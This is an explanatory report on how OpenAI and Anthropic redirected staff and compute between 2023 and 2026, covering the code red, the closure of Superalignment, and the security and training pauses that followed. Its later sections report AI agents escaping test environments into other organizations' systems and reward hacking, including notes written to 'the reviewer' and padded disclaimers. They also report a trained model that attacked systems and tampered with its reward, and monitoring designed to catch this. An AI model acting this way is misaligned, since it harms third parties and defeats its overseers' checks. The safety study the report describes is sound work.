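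OpenAI returned to its advertising plans before the eight weeks were over. On 16 January, 46 days after the memo, it announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026). The first ads appeared on 9 February. By then OpenAI had asked participating brands to spend at least $200,000 each, according to an Adweek report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts displaying ads to some ChatGPT users in the US* (2026).

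OpenAI had been testing types of advertisement before the code red, so little work may have remained. It still had to finish a product, write advertising rules and find advertisers, and it did so within ten weeks of putting the project on hold. Some of the advertising staff probably kept working throughout or stopped for only a few weeks.

The pause in Sora was also incomplete. On 11 December, Altman spoke to CNBC alongside Disney's chief executive about a $1 billion deal that would let people make short AI videos with more than 200 Disney characters. Engineers may have paused their work on Sora, but OpenAI signed this deal for it in the second week of the code red.

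OpenAI does not seem to have announced the end of the code red. The latest clue is a Slack message sent to employees on 6 February, after the planned eight weeks had passed. According to CNBC, as relayed by Business Today (2026), the message said that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month and that an updated chat model would arrive within days.

The renewed growth is weak evidence that moving staff worked. OpenAI had released two models that were mostly complete before anyone moved. In January it also extended its cheap $8-a-month Go subscription to the United States and other countries (Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). Altman had said in December that the damage was smaller than he had feared, so some recovery was likely anyway.

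### How compute credits redirect research

The code red mostly concerned a product and was supposed to last eight weeks. OpenAI had already begun redirecting its researchers more gradually, with no end date. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with ten current and former employees, that the company was moving resources from experimental research to the large language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

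Researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. Several people close to the company said that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or granted them too little compute to test their ideas properly.

A small grant of chips can stop a project almost as effectively as a refusal. Suppose a researcher needs 200 chips for a month to test whether a new way of training models beats the usual one, and she receives 20. She can run the experiment on a much smaller model, but methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, so a good result won't convince anybody and her next application will be weak. After a few rounds of this, she may join a language model team, where chips are easier to get, or look for another employer, even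 if nobody orders her to.

Refusing researchers' applications for chips is easier for management than declaring a code red. It takes effect as soon as executives decide on the next round of applications, and it requires no memo that might leak. Each refusal is a judgment on one proposal, so employees find the overall policy hard to dispute. Unlike a researcher on a temporary transfer, one who changes subject because she can't get chips has no promise of going back, and her old project has probably lost its other members too.

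It also wastes time, because researchers may spend months on applications and undersized experiments before they accept that the company doesn't want the work. A clear order would have let them move at once. One person told the Financial Times that life outside the central teams became "increasingly political". A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing in theory to pursue other research, but that resources for it were so hard to get that one felt like "a second-class citizen".

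People familiar with the matter said the teams behind Sora and the DALL-E image generator felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. That period began well before December 2025, so the shift must have begun before the code red, though the code red probably made it harder to argue for work that didn't help ChatGPT.

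### Three departures, and Chen's reply

The Financial Times linked the shift to the departures of three senior people, though their reasons seem to have differed. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it learned before. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist.

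People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model design was more promising. This is an ordinary reason for a laboratory to refuse a proposal, and Pachocki may well have been right. But his view also favored the company's main product, so outsiders can't tell whether a company under less commercial pressure would have given Tworek the chips. If a vice president with Tworek's record couldn't get them, a junior researcher with an equally unusual idea had little chance.

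Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025. He suggested that OpenAI's economic research was moving away from impartial work and towards work that promoted the company. There is no sign that he lacked compute. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should behave towards users, joined Anthropic in January. Her case concerns user safety more than research budgets.

Chen rejected the Financial Times' account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", and that researchers were exploring questions beyond any single product in hundreds of projects they had started themselves.

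Chen and the ten employees could all be right. Research into better ways to pretrain language models or make them reason is foundational, and it could take most of the company's compute while projects on other kinds of AI received almost none. OpenAI could also have hundreds of projects but give many of them very few chips. Chen didn't say how much research compute went to work outside language models before and after the shift, and OpenAI would have to publish those figures to settle the matter.

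The employees' accounts may be skewed, because a laboratory can't fund every idea and people whose requests it refused are more likely to talk to a reporter. One former employee who spoke to the newspaper partly defended the policy, saying that an expensive race often requires a company to concentrate on what it knows best. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argued that the company's main advantage was no longer its research but the habits of ChatGPT's users. If she is right, spending more on ChatGPT made business sense even if it made OpenAI a worse place for unusual research.

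### From pausing side projects to closing them

In 2026 OpenAI began closing projects. Its leaders wanted to concentrate on coding tools and business customers, largely because Anthropic had succeeded with both. Senior officials said that "doing everything all at once" had put the company on the defensive, according to Calcalist's *Code red*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

The best-known project OpenAI shut down was Sora, whose app it had released only in September 2025. Each Sora clip took minutes to produce and needed far more processing power than text or still images, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Closing the service therefore freed chips for other work almost immediately. It is unclear how many of the researchers who built Sora moved to language models, kept working on video in another form, or left.

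Altman told Disney's leaders about the decision in advance and said the companies were still discussing other ways to collaborate, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. But by August OpenAI was winding down the Disney partnership, along with its Atlas web browser, which it had launched less than a year earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), drawing on an article in TIME, reports that the company moved resources to Codex, its coding agent, and combined the product and computing teams of Codex and ChatGPT. Unlike the code red, this reorganization had no planned end.

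The new priorities cast some doubt on the goal Altman chose in December. That month, Kahn and colleagues cited an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40 percent of the market for business customers, against 27 percent for OpenAI and 21 percent for Google. OpenAI disputed the figures and noted that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. Still, the threat from Anthropic was visible when Altman used the code red to defend a consumer chatbot against Google. He also delayed some work on agents, which OpenAI would soon need to compete with Anthropic. If the DeepMind engineer who criticized Google's late turn to coding was right, Google had made a similar mistake.

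Altman later admitted part of this, telling TIME in August that OpenAI had made missteps in "product direction" and had fallen behind "specifically on pretraining". Rumors had circulated in December that many of OpenAI's large pretraining runs in 2025 had failed to produce better models. An eight-week code red, staffed partly from the advertising team, could do little to fix pretraining. It was the company's deeper problem, but Altman's list of goals in December left it out and consisted mostly of things that OpenAI could improve quickly.

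### User safety

None of the published accounts of the memo lists safety work among the projects Altman delayed or mentions transfers of safety staff. The safety concern is that the people improving ChatGPT were working towards a goal that could make it less safe for users.

This tension predated the code red. During 2025 OpenAI faced lawsuits and criticism over users who had suffered mental health crises, some of them fatal, after long conversations with ChatGPT. The company made the chatbot less flattering, introduced parental controls, encouraged people in very long conversations to take breaks, and worked on a system to estimate users' ages. In October, according to a New York Times report relayed by Gizmodo, executives declared a "code orange", one level below a code red. They said competition was intense and the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and they set a goal of increasing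 daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it would relax some of its restrictions, let ChatGPT show more personality and allow erotica for verified adults. The timing makes it plausible that the code orange led to this decision, but doesn't prove it.

The December memo took the same direction. The Wall Street Journal, in a report that Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* discusses, said Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include people's ratings of answers, which a developer can use in post-training by rewarding the model for the kind of answer that people rate highly. But people often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained this way can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them when it shouldn't. This can be dangerous for someone in a mental health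 crisis. OpenAI had just spent months reducing sycophancy in its models.

Simo gave a much more favorable picture when OpenAI launched GPT-5.2. She said that the company was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and that it released models only when it was confident that staff had followed the safety procedures. Her claim rested on OpenAI's own benchmarks. Even if accurate, it is weak evidence about the effect of the code red, because OpenAI had done most of the work on GPT-5.2 beforehand. A lawsuit filed the same day, which alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, is also weak evidence because it must concern earlier models. A comparison of ChatGPT's sycophancy before December and after the changes OpenAI made during the code red would be better evidence, but none appears to be public.

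Vallone's departure suggests that the pressure reached the people responsible for users' safety. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. She did not comment, so it is unclear whether she lacked staff, compute or authority, or thought no team could do the job while the rest of the company was trying to get people to use the chatbot more.

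## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023, almost two and a half years before its code red, OpenAI announced a new safety team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It said it would devote a fifth of its compute to the problem. The announcement did not follow an emergency order, and OpenAI did not name any projects that would stop to make room or mention any power to pull staff from other teams.

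### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI thought it could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, made the problem his core research focus and co-led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

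OpenAI aligned its models largely by rewarding them for answers that people rated highly. This stops working when people can't tell whether an answer is good, for example when a model writes a program too long and strange for anyone to check. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. To trust such a system, the team would use AI models to help people judge its answers, and would automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

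The plan depended on computing power as well as people, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### What the 20 percent could mean

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a share of the computing power it had "secured to date", so the amount promised would not grow when OpenAI bought more chips. The total may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The announcement did not give that total.

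OpenAI's four-year compute pledge had a deadline, July 2027, but no schedule for providing the compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team how the amount would be calculated. The pledge could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

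If the compute secured by July 2023 came to 1,000 units of computing time, OpenAI owed the team 200. It could have delivered 50 units a year, or 10 a year for three years and 170 in the last. Under the second schedule, the researchers would have had almost nothing by the summer of 2024, even though OpenAI was still keeping its promise. Waiting would also have put less strain on the company, because 170 units would be a much smaller share of its compute in 2027 than in 2023. But the delay would have held back the researchers, who needed early experiments to learn which methods were worth testing on a large scale.

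The announcement was also unclear about which teams would get the compute. OpenAI promised the 20 percent to "this effort" in the same sentence that introduced the new team. Further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so other teams could also claim a share if they worked on aligning superintelligence. Making ChatGPT safer should not have counted, because OpenAI described the safety of its current models as existing work, separate from the new team's.

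### Who joined, and what they published

OpenAI did not say how many people joined the Superalignment team. They came from other teams across the company and from its previous alignment team, most of which joined, according to Leike. Kahn reported that about 25 people were left when the team closed in May 2024. Nobody has published how many of them had previously done capabilities work.

The old alignment team had worked on training models with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate other AI, and training AI to do alignment research. All three were close to the new plan, so these researchers needed little time to ramp up. But moving them added almost nothing to OpenAI's safety work, because they were already doing it. Sutskever was the clearest case of redirection.

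OpenAI also tried to recruit successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, telling them "this is your time to make the switch". It considered alignment a machine learning problem, so it evidently expected their skills to carry over. Even so, the team stayed small. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 would have been about 3 percent of the company. OpenAI had promised the team a much larger share of its compute.

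The team's best-known paper came out in December 2023, about five months after the announcement. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superintelligence, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a stronger one. They trained a model of roughly GPT-2's ability on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and on language tasks it came close to GPT-3.5's level when the training also favored its own confident answers over conflicting labels.

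This was a useful start, but GPT-4 had probably met similar tasks in pretraining, and a superintelligence might have to do things that no human text describes. The method also worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The team's second large project, on finding recognizable concepts inside GPT-4, was published in June 2024, after the team had closed. Sutskever and Leike were both co-authors. Both projects needed access to GPT-4 and a fair amount of compute, so the team had at least some chips. Kahn's source said that the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

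### How OpenAI refused the compute

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions.

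In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after that, but a sixth said it had been a problem from the start.

The five accounts suggest that the team suffered from an unusual fight among the company's leaders, while the sixth suggests that it would have run short of compute anyway. Both explanations are probably partly right. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win the team its compute. If the promise had given the team a fixed amount each quarter, it would not have needed anyone to argue for it.

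OpenAI had assigned people to the team for years but decided on their chips a few months at a time, and the team had to compete for them with products and the training of new models. Giving chips to ChatGPT produced visible benefits within weeks, while the benefit of aligning a superintelligence was years away and hard to measure. OpenAI had not promised a particular amount of compute in any quarter, so no single refusal broke its promise, and an executive who turned down a request could reasonably say that the company had until 2027 to make up the difference. OpenAI's executives also decided case by case in 2025 and 2026, when they refused compute credits to researchers who worked on things other than language models.

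Chips were scarce, and a team of about 25 may not have had enough good experiments to use a fifth of the company's compute, so the executives had some reason to give it less. But this can't explain why the team received so much less than it was promised while it was asking for more, unless most of its requests were weak. No published account says the executives thought they were, and McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

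Outsiders could not check any of this at the time because they did not know how much compute OpenAI had secured or how much the team used. Departing employees also had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and would change the paperwork, but some of Kahn's sources still feared losing their shares and spoke anonymously. The public learned of the refusals only after the team had closed.

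### The end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI had dissolved the team by 17 May, 317 days into a four-year programme. That day Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

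OpenAI told the remaining members that it would reassign them within the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Schulman followed him there in August.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based on rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". As Kahn pointed out, this put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make more powerful future models safe. Altman and Brockman did not say how much compute the team had received.

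In a US Senate letter (2024) sent in July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it still planned to honor the 20 percent commitment, what steps it was taking to do so and, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was spending on safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had delivered so far.

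In a 1 August post that NDTV reproduces, Altman repeated that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but that is only partly true. The original announcement left room for several teams, but it did not promise the compute to safety efforts in general, which could include filters for ChatGPT or tests of a new model before release. Under Altman's version, OpenAI could count work it would have had to do anyway to sell its products.

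### Whether the work ended or spread

OpenAI's defenders can reasonably say that it spread alignment work through the company instead of ending it. About 25 people kept their jobs, and working closer to model development may have helped them. Google and Meta made the same argument when they moved their responsible-AI staff. Some of the research also continued. Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the December 2023 paper, led a study published in March 2025 on detecting misbehavior. It used a version of the team's original idea of having AI supervise AI, with one model reading another's written reasoning.

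But this reading fits the safety of current models better than the problem the team was set up to solve. OpenAI argued in 2023 that its existing methods would fail on systems much smarter than people, and that it needed new ones before such systems arrived. Researchers on product or model teams have to deal first with the faults of the next release. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026, Sutskever said that the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had founded and led the team, so he could be expected to rate it highly.

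Many of the relevant people left OpenAI instead of continuing the work on other teams. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from various teams who had left in the months before the closure. In August 2024 Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported, citing a former researcher, that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone. That estimate came from a critic of the company and covers more than the Superalignment team. Still, with both leaders gone too, it is hard to believe that the programme of July 2023 continued at anything like its intended size. To show otherwise, OpenAI would have to publish how many of the 25 still worked on aligning superintelligence a year later, and with how much compute.

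OpenAI closed two other teams with related purposes. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified in the Musk case that the team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly concerned that a few companies might gain too much power (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI closed the team in October 2024 and planned to move its members to other teams, but Campbell testified that about half of them left. In February 2026 OpenAI also broke up Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. OpenAI said they had moved to other parts of the company and were doing similar work, but did not say where.

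## Staff moved to security and safety at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to other organizations' computer systems during tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, on 21 July. Anthropic investigated its own tests in response and reported three cases on 30 July.

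Anthropic and OpenAI both moved engineers to security work in 2026 and held back some training. Both also named work they had stopped, which OpenAI had not done in its 2023 Superalignment announcement. But most of the people known to have moved were engineers who went to security, and neither company has said much about moving anyone to alignment.

### Anthropic's transfers began in April

The main source on Anthropic is its 31 August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In early April, the security team directed a company-wide effort to harden Anthropic's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. A security team can't usually stop product development, so it presumably had strong backing from the leadership.

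Anthropic gave several reasons for the effort. Its new model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that its existing controls were not built for. The company was also adding infrastructure so quickly that security work had to grow with it.

Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security, and product teams paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most had met them by early summer, so the typical transfer probably lasted no more than about three months.

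Anthropic transferred the engineers in the spring, and most had probably returned to their old work before it learned of the July incidents. A team can't have met its exit criteria by early summer if its members moved in August. Press reports differ on whether the transfers came before or after the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported in September that Anthropic "is seconding" 150 product engineers, as if this were a new response. The mistake is easy to make because the post begins with changes from the previous month and mentions the transfers only near the end.

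Anthropic's post gives a fuller account of a redirection than Google or OpenAI gave of their code reds. It includes the number of product engineers who moved (150), the work that stopped and a condition for going back. It doesn't include the number of researchers who moved or the total number of product engineers at Anthropic, so we can't tell what share the 150 were. Anthropic also didn't publish the exit criteria, so it is hard to judge how strict they were. It wrote the post a month after admitting to embarrassing incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been working on security for some time.

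The results it lists are mostly infrastructure changes. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. It also retired old systems and made unexpected behavior on its machines easier to see. Many of the 150 must have been useful quickly, because a product engineer who has built one of those internal services can add an identity check to it without learning a new field.

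Anthropic admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside organizations ran for the company. The July incidents happened in a third party's test environment with a misconfigured internet connection and did not involve Anthropic's own defenses. They are therefore little evidence of how well the 150 engineers did their work, but they show that a company can move many people to security and still overlook an important risk.

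In late October, Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup, said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Reuters reported this in an article that The Indian Express published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included some business contacts and basic user records. Neither side mentioned model weights, which the spring effort was meant to protect, but the break-in shows that meeting the exit criteria had not made Anthropic's systems secure.

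### The freeze on training environments

Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. If the scoring in one of these practice tasks is faulty, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and a model that learns it on one task may try to exploit similar flaws in others.

In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

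By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. The company had also found that some runs accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

The freeze stopped people from adding or editing environments, but Anthropic doesn't say that it stopped training. The teams for environment quality and monitoring used the month to rebuild the underlying software, while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could use it in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

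Anthropic redirected the environment owners without transferring them. They kept their managers and their subject, but for a month they could repair environments but not add new ones to production. They needed almost no ramp-up time because they were looking for faults in environments they had built. Anthropic did not say how many owners there were or how much of the month they spent on repairs.

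The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret. It includes tasks that were simply broken, which may waste computing power without teaching a model anything harmful. But the true share may have been higher, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that its tools had missed some flawed environments.

To test the effects of such environments, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model had reward-hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, even when that meant doing harm. In simulations it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model behaved far less badly in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

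The experiment is good evidence that repairing environments is useful alignment work, even when the people doing it are not alignment researchers. It is weaker evidence of how much the April freeze achieved, because it used a high concentration of bad environments. In the production mix, flagged environments were a minority, and Anthropic's public models had also had alignment training. Anthropic suspects that its investment in quality control prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws contributed to the ones it had. Both are plausible, but nobody has trained the same production model with and without the April repairs.

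### Anthropic's pauses in the summer

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside organizations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. By 31 August it had restarted both. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks while it built a tool to detect models trying to get out of them. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until a newer version of the tool was ready.

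These pauses make Anthropic look more like OpenAI than it did in mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's decision to pause some work with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic had probably already paused the higher-risk environments by then, but it did not describe that pause publicly until two weeks later.

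### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's first step after the Hugging Face incident was to stop running its most advanced models on its research computers for any work, not just training, in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. That must have interrupted much of its research on agents, which depends on letting models write and run programs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company restored a limited and more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what could resume.

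OpenAI also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It wrote in September that it had not halted all research, and that some work had resumed under stronger controls while other work had not. Headlines such as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) made this sound like a complete stop.

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It required its strictest security for all work with Astra, and on 18 August much of that work was still on hold until staff could move it to safer computing environments. OpenAI's largest planned RL run was also on hold.

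OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, 38 days after disclosing the incident, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra, AFP reported. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause may have delayed OpenAI's next model more than Astra itself.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a Bloomberg podcast in September that the company had slowed several runs and gone through a very painful reset of many of its processes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). OpenAI's 18 August post also mentions great cost and delays to frontier research. Neither source gives the number of researchers affected.

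| Company | What it stopped | When | What it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to production RL environments | About a month from April | Flagged environments returned after repairs |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer | Most RL by 31 August, but not every environment |
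| OpenAI | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | From July | Some work, case by case |
| OpenAI | RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Smaller-scale work first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The whole run |
| OpenAI | Training of its newest models, a second time | From late September | Unclear |

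OpenAI's second halt came about a month after the large run restarted. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian article that draws on the Associated Press, dates the halt to 28 September and attributes it to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US federal government websites. The Press Trust of India tied the halt to a different incident, on 20 September, and quoted OpenAI as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

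That wording covers evaluations and ordinary runs of models with tools, as well as training. If OpenAI applied it literally, the halt also stopped a good deal of safety research, because alignment researchers need to watch advanced models use tools. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it had resumed by November.

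### What a pause does for safety work

When a company pauses training, its training staff have time for other work, but they may not spend that time on safety. An RL researcher whose run is on hold can help secure the research computers, or analyze old results and prepare the next run. OpenAI wrote that it used the two weeks to harden and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring, but it did not say who did this work.

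Under the July restrictions, alignment researchers also had to wait for secure environments. OpenAI partly made up for this by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so for a few weeks these researchers could restart experiments while some capabilities researchers could not. This didn't require anyone to change jobs, and the advantage ended once the rest of the work had moved.

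The new monitoring system has longer-lasting effects because it gives researchers on the safety, security and research teams a recurring safety duty on top of their usual work. If it detects a probable violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts those teams, which are expected to stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false.

Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 percent as much as running the models being monitored. If a training run needs 1,000 chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring them takes the equivalent of about 200 more. Superalignment was promised the same percentage, but the monitoring figure is a share of something much smaller than the company's total compute, and it goes to monitoring instead of research. OpenAI requires monitoring for every RL training run and evaluation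 with tools on its more capable models, so the compute for monitoring grows with the amount of that work, and nobody has to ask executives for it each quarter.

### A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Two people said he had recently taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems.

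A "production engineer" usually keeps a company's live services running. These engineers already know the servers, networks and access rights that a security project has to change, so they are a sensible group to move in a hurry, but they are not researchers. There is no public figure for how many production engineers OpenAI has. The quarter that Sottiaux moved would be 50 people if OpenAI has 200, and 10 if it has 40. The claim rests on a single anonymous source, and Reuters doesn't say whether the engineers had a date or a condition for returning.

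In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman described OpenAI's security work but not who does it. OpenAI uses its own models to check new code for flaws, look for ways into its systems, and handle almost all security alerts before a person sees them. It is also investing in ordinary protections such as separating networks and limiting access. In its August post, OpenAI predicted that models would soon do most security work. If that is right, security may need extra engineers only for a short time, to rebuild old systems and connect the automated tools. But much of the danger in 2026 came from the models themselves, so someone still has to check the work of the models used for security.

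### Few known transfers to alignment

Anthropic treats security, safeguards and alignment as separate goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for its safety work. The company expects many of the roadmap's goals to need large efforts across many departments.

By that division, Anthropic has not reported moving anyone to alignment in the spring. The 150 product engineers went to security, reliability and privacy, and some of the reliability work may have had little to do with AI safety. The researchers went to safeguards and security. At OpenAI, the only group publicly known to have moved was the production engineers who went to security. OpenAI wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and applying its main techniques at more stages of training, but it announced no transfers to alignment.

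Some researchers probably did move to safety work in 2026. Companies don't announce every researcher who changes projects, and the work on Anthropic's environments shows that RL staff can do valuable alignment work without changing teams. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many researchers moved to any kind of safety work that year, so the figure of 150 engineers can't be used to estimate the number of researchers.

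Starting with security made sense because the incidents had exposed specific weaknesses that hundreds of engineers could fix in parallel. Alignment offered fewer tasks that a newcomer could start right away. Anthropic found two alignment problems in its models, a tendency to explain away evidence that a test was real and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. A month after disclosing the incidents, it was still working out whether the models had known they were on the real internet, and it would have been hard to give 150 extra people useful work on that question.

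### The dispute over the preparedness team

While OpenAI was moving engineers to security, it also changed the teams that assessed its models' dangers. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving after a reorganization by 12 July, before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI лишилась руководителя направления безопасности на фоне масштабной перестройки управления* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Mark Chen told staff that Mia Glaese would lead both research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led individual safety teams, temporarily took over Heidecke's duties. Chen said that safety staff had to join decisions earlier because OpenAI was training and releasing models more often.

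In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff on separate teams took responsibility for different areas, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the newspaper's account on 18 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

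Engadget also reports that OpenAI described the change as "streamlining" before its planned IPO. The disagreement may be partly about words. If OpenAI only divided the preparedness work among other teams, it can reasonably deny that the work has ended, even though people on the old team can reasonably think that their team has gone. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people worked on these assessments in June and in September.

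The Next Web made the best case for dividing the team. It argued that warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them, because the people who write the assessments do not build the models. Google and Meta had made a similar argument for moving their responsible-AI staff.

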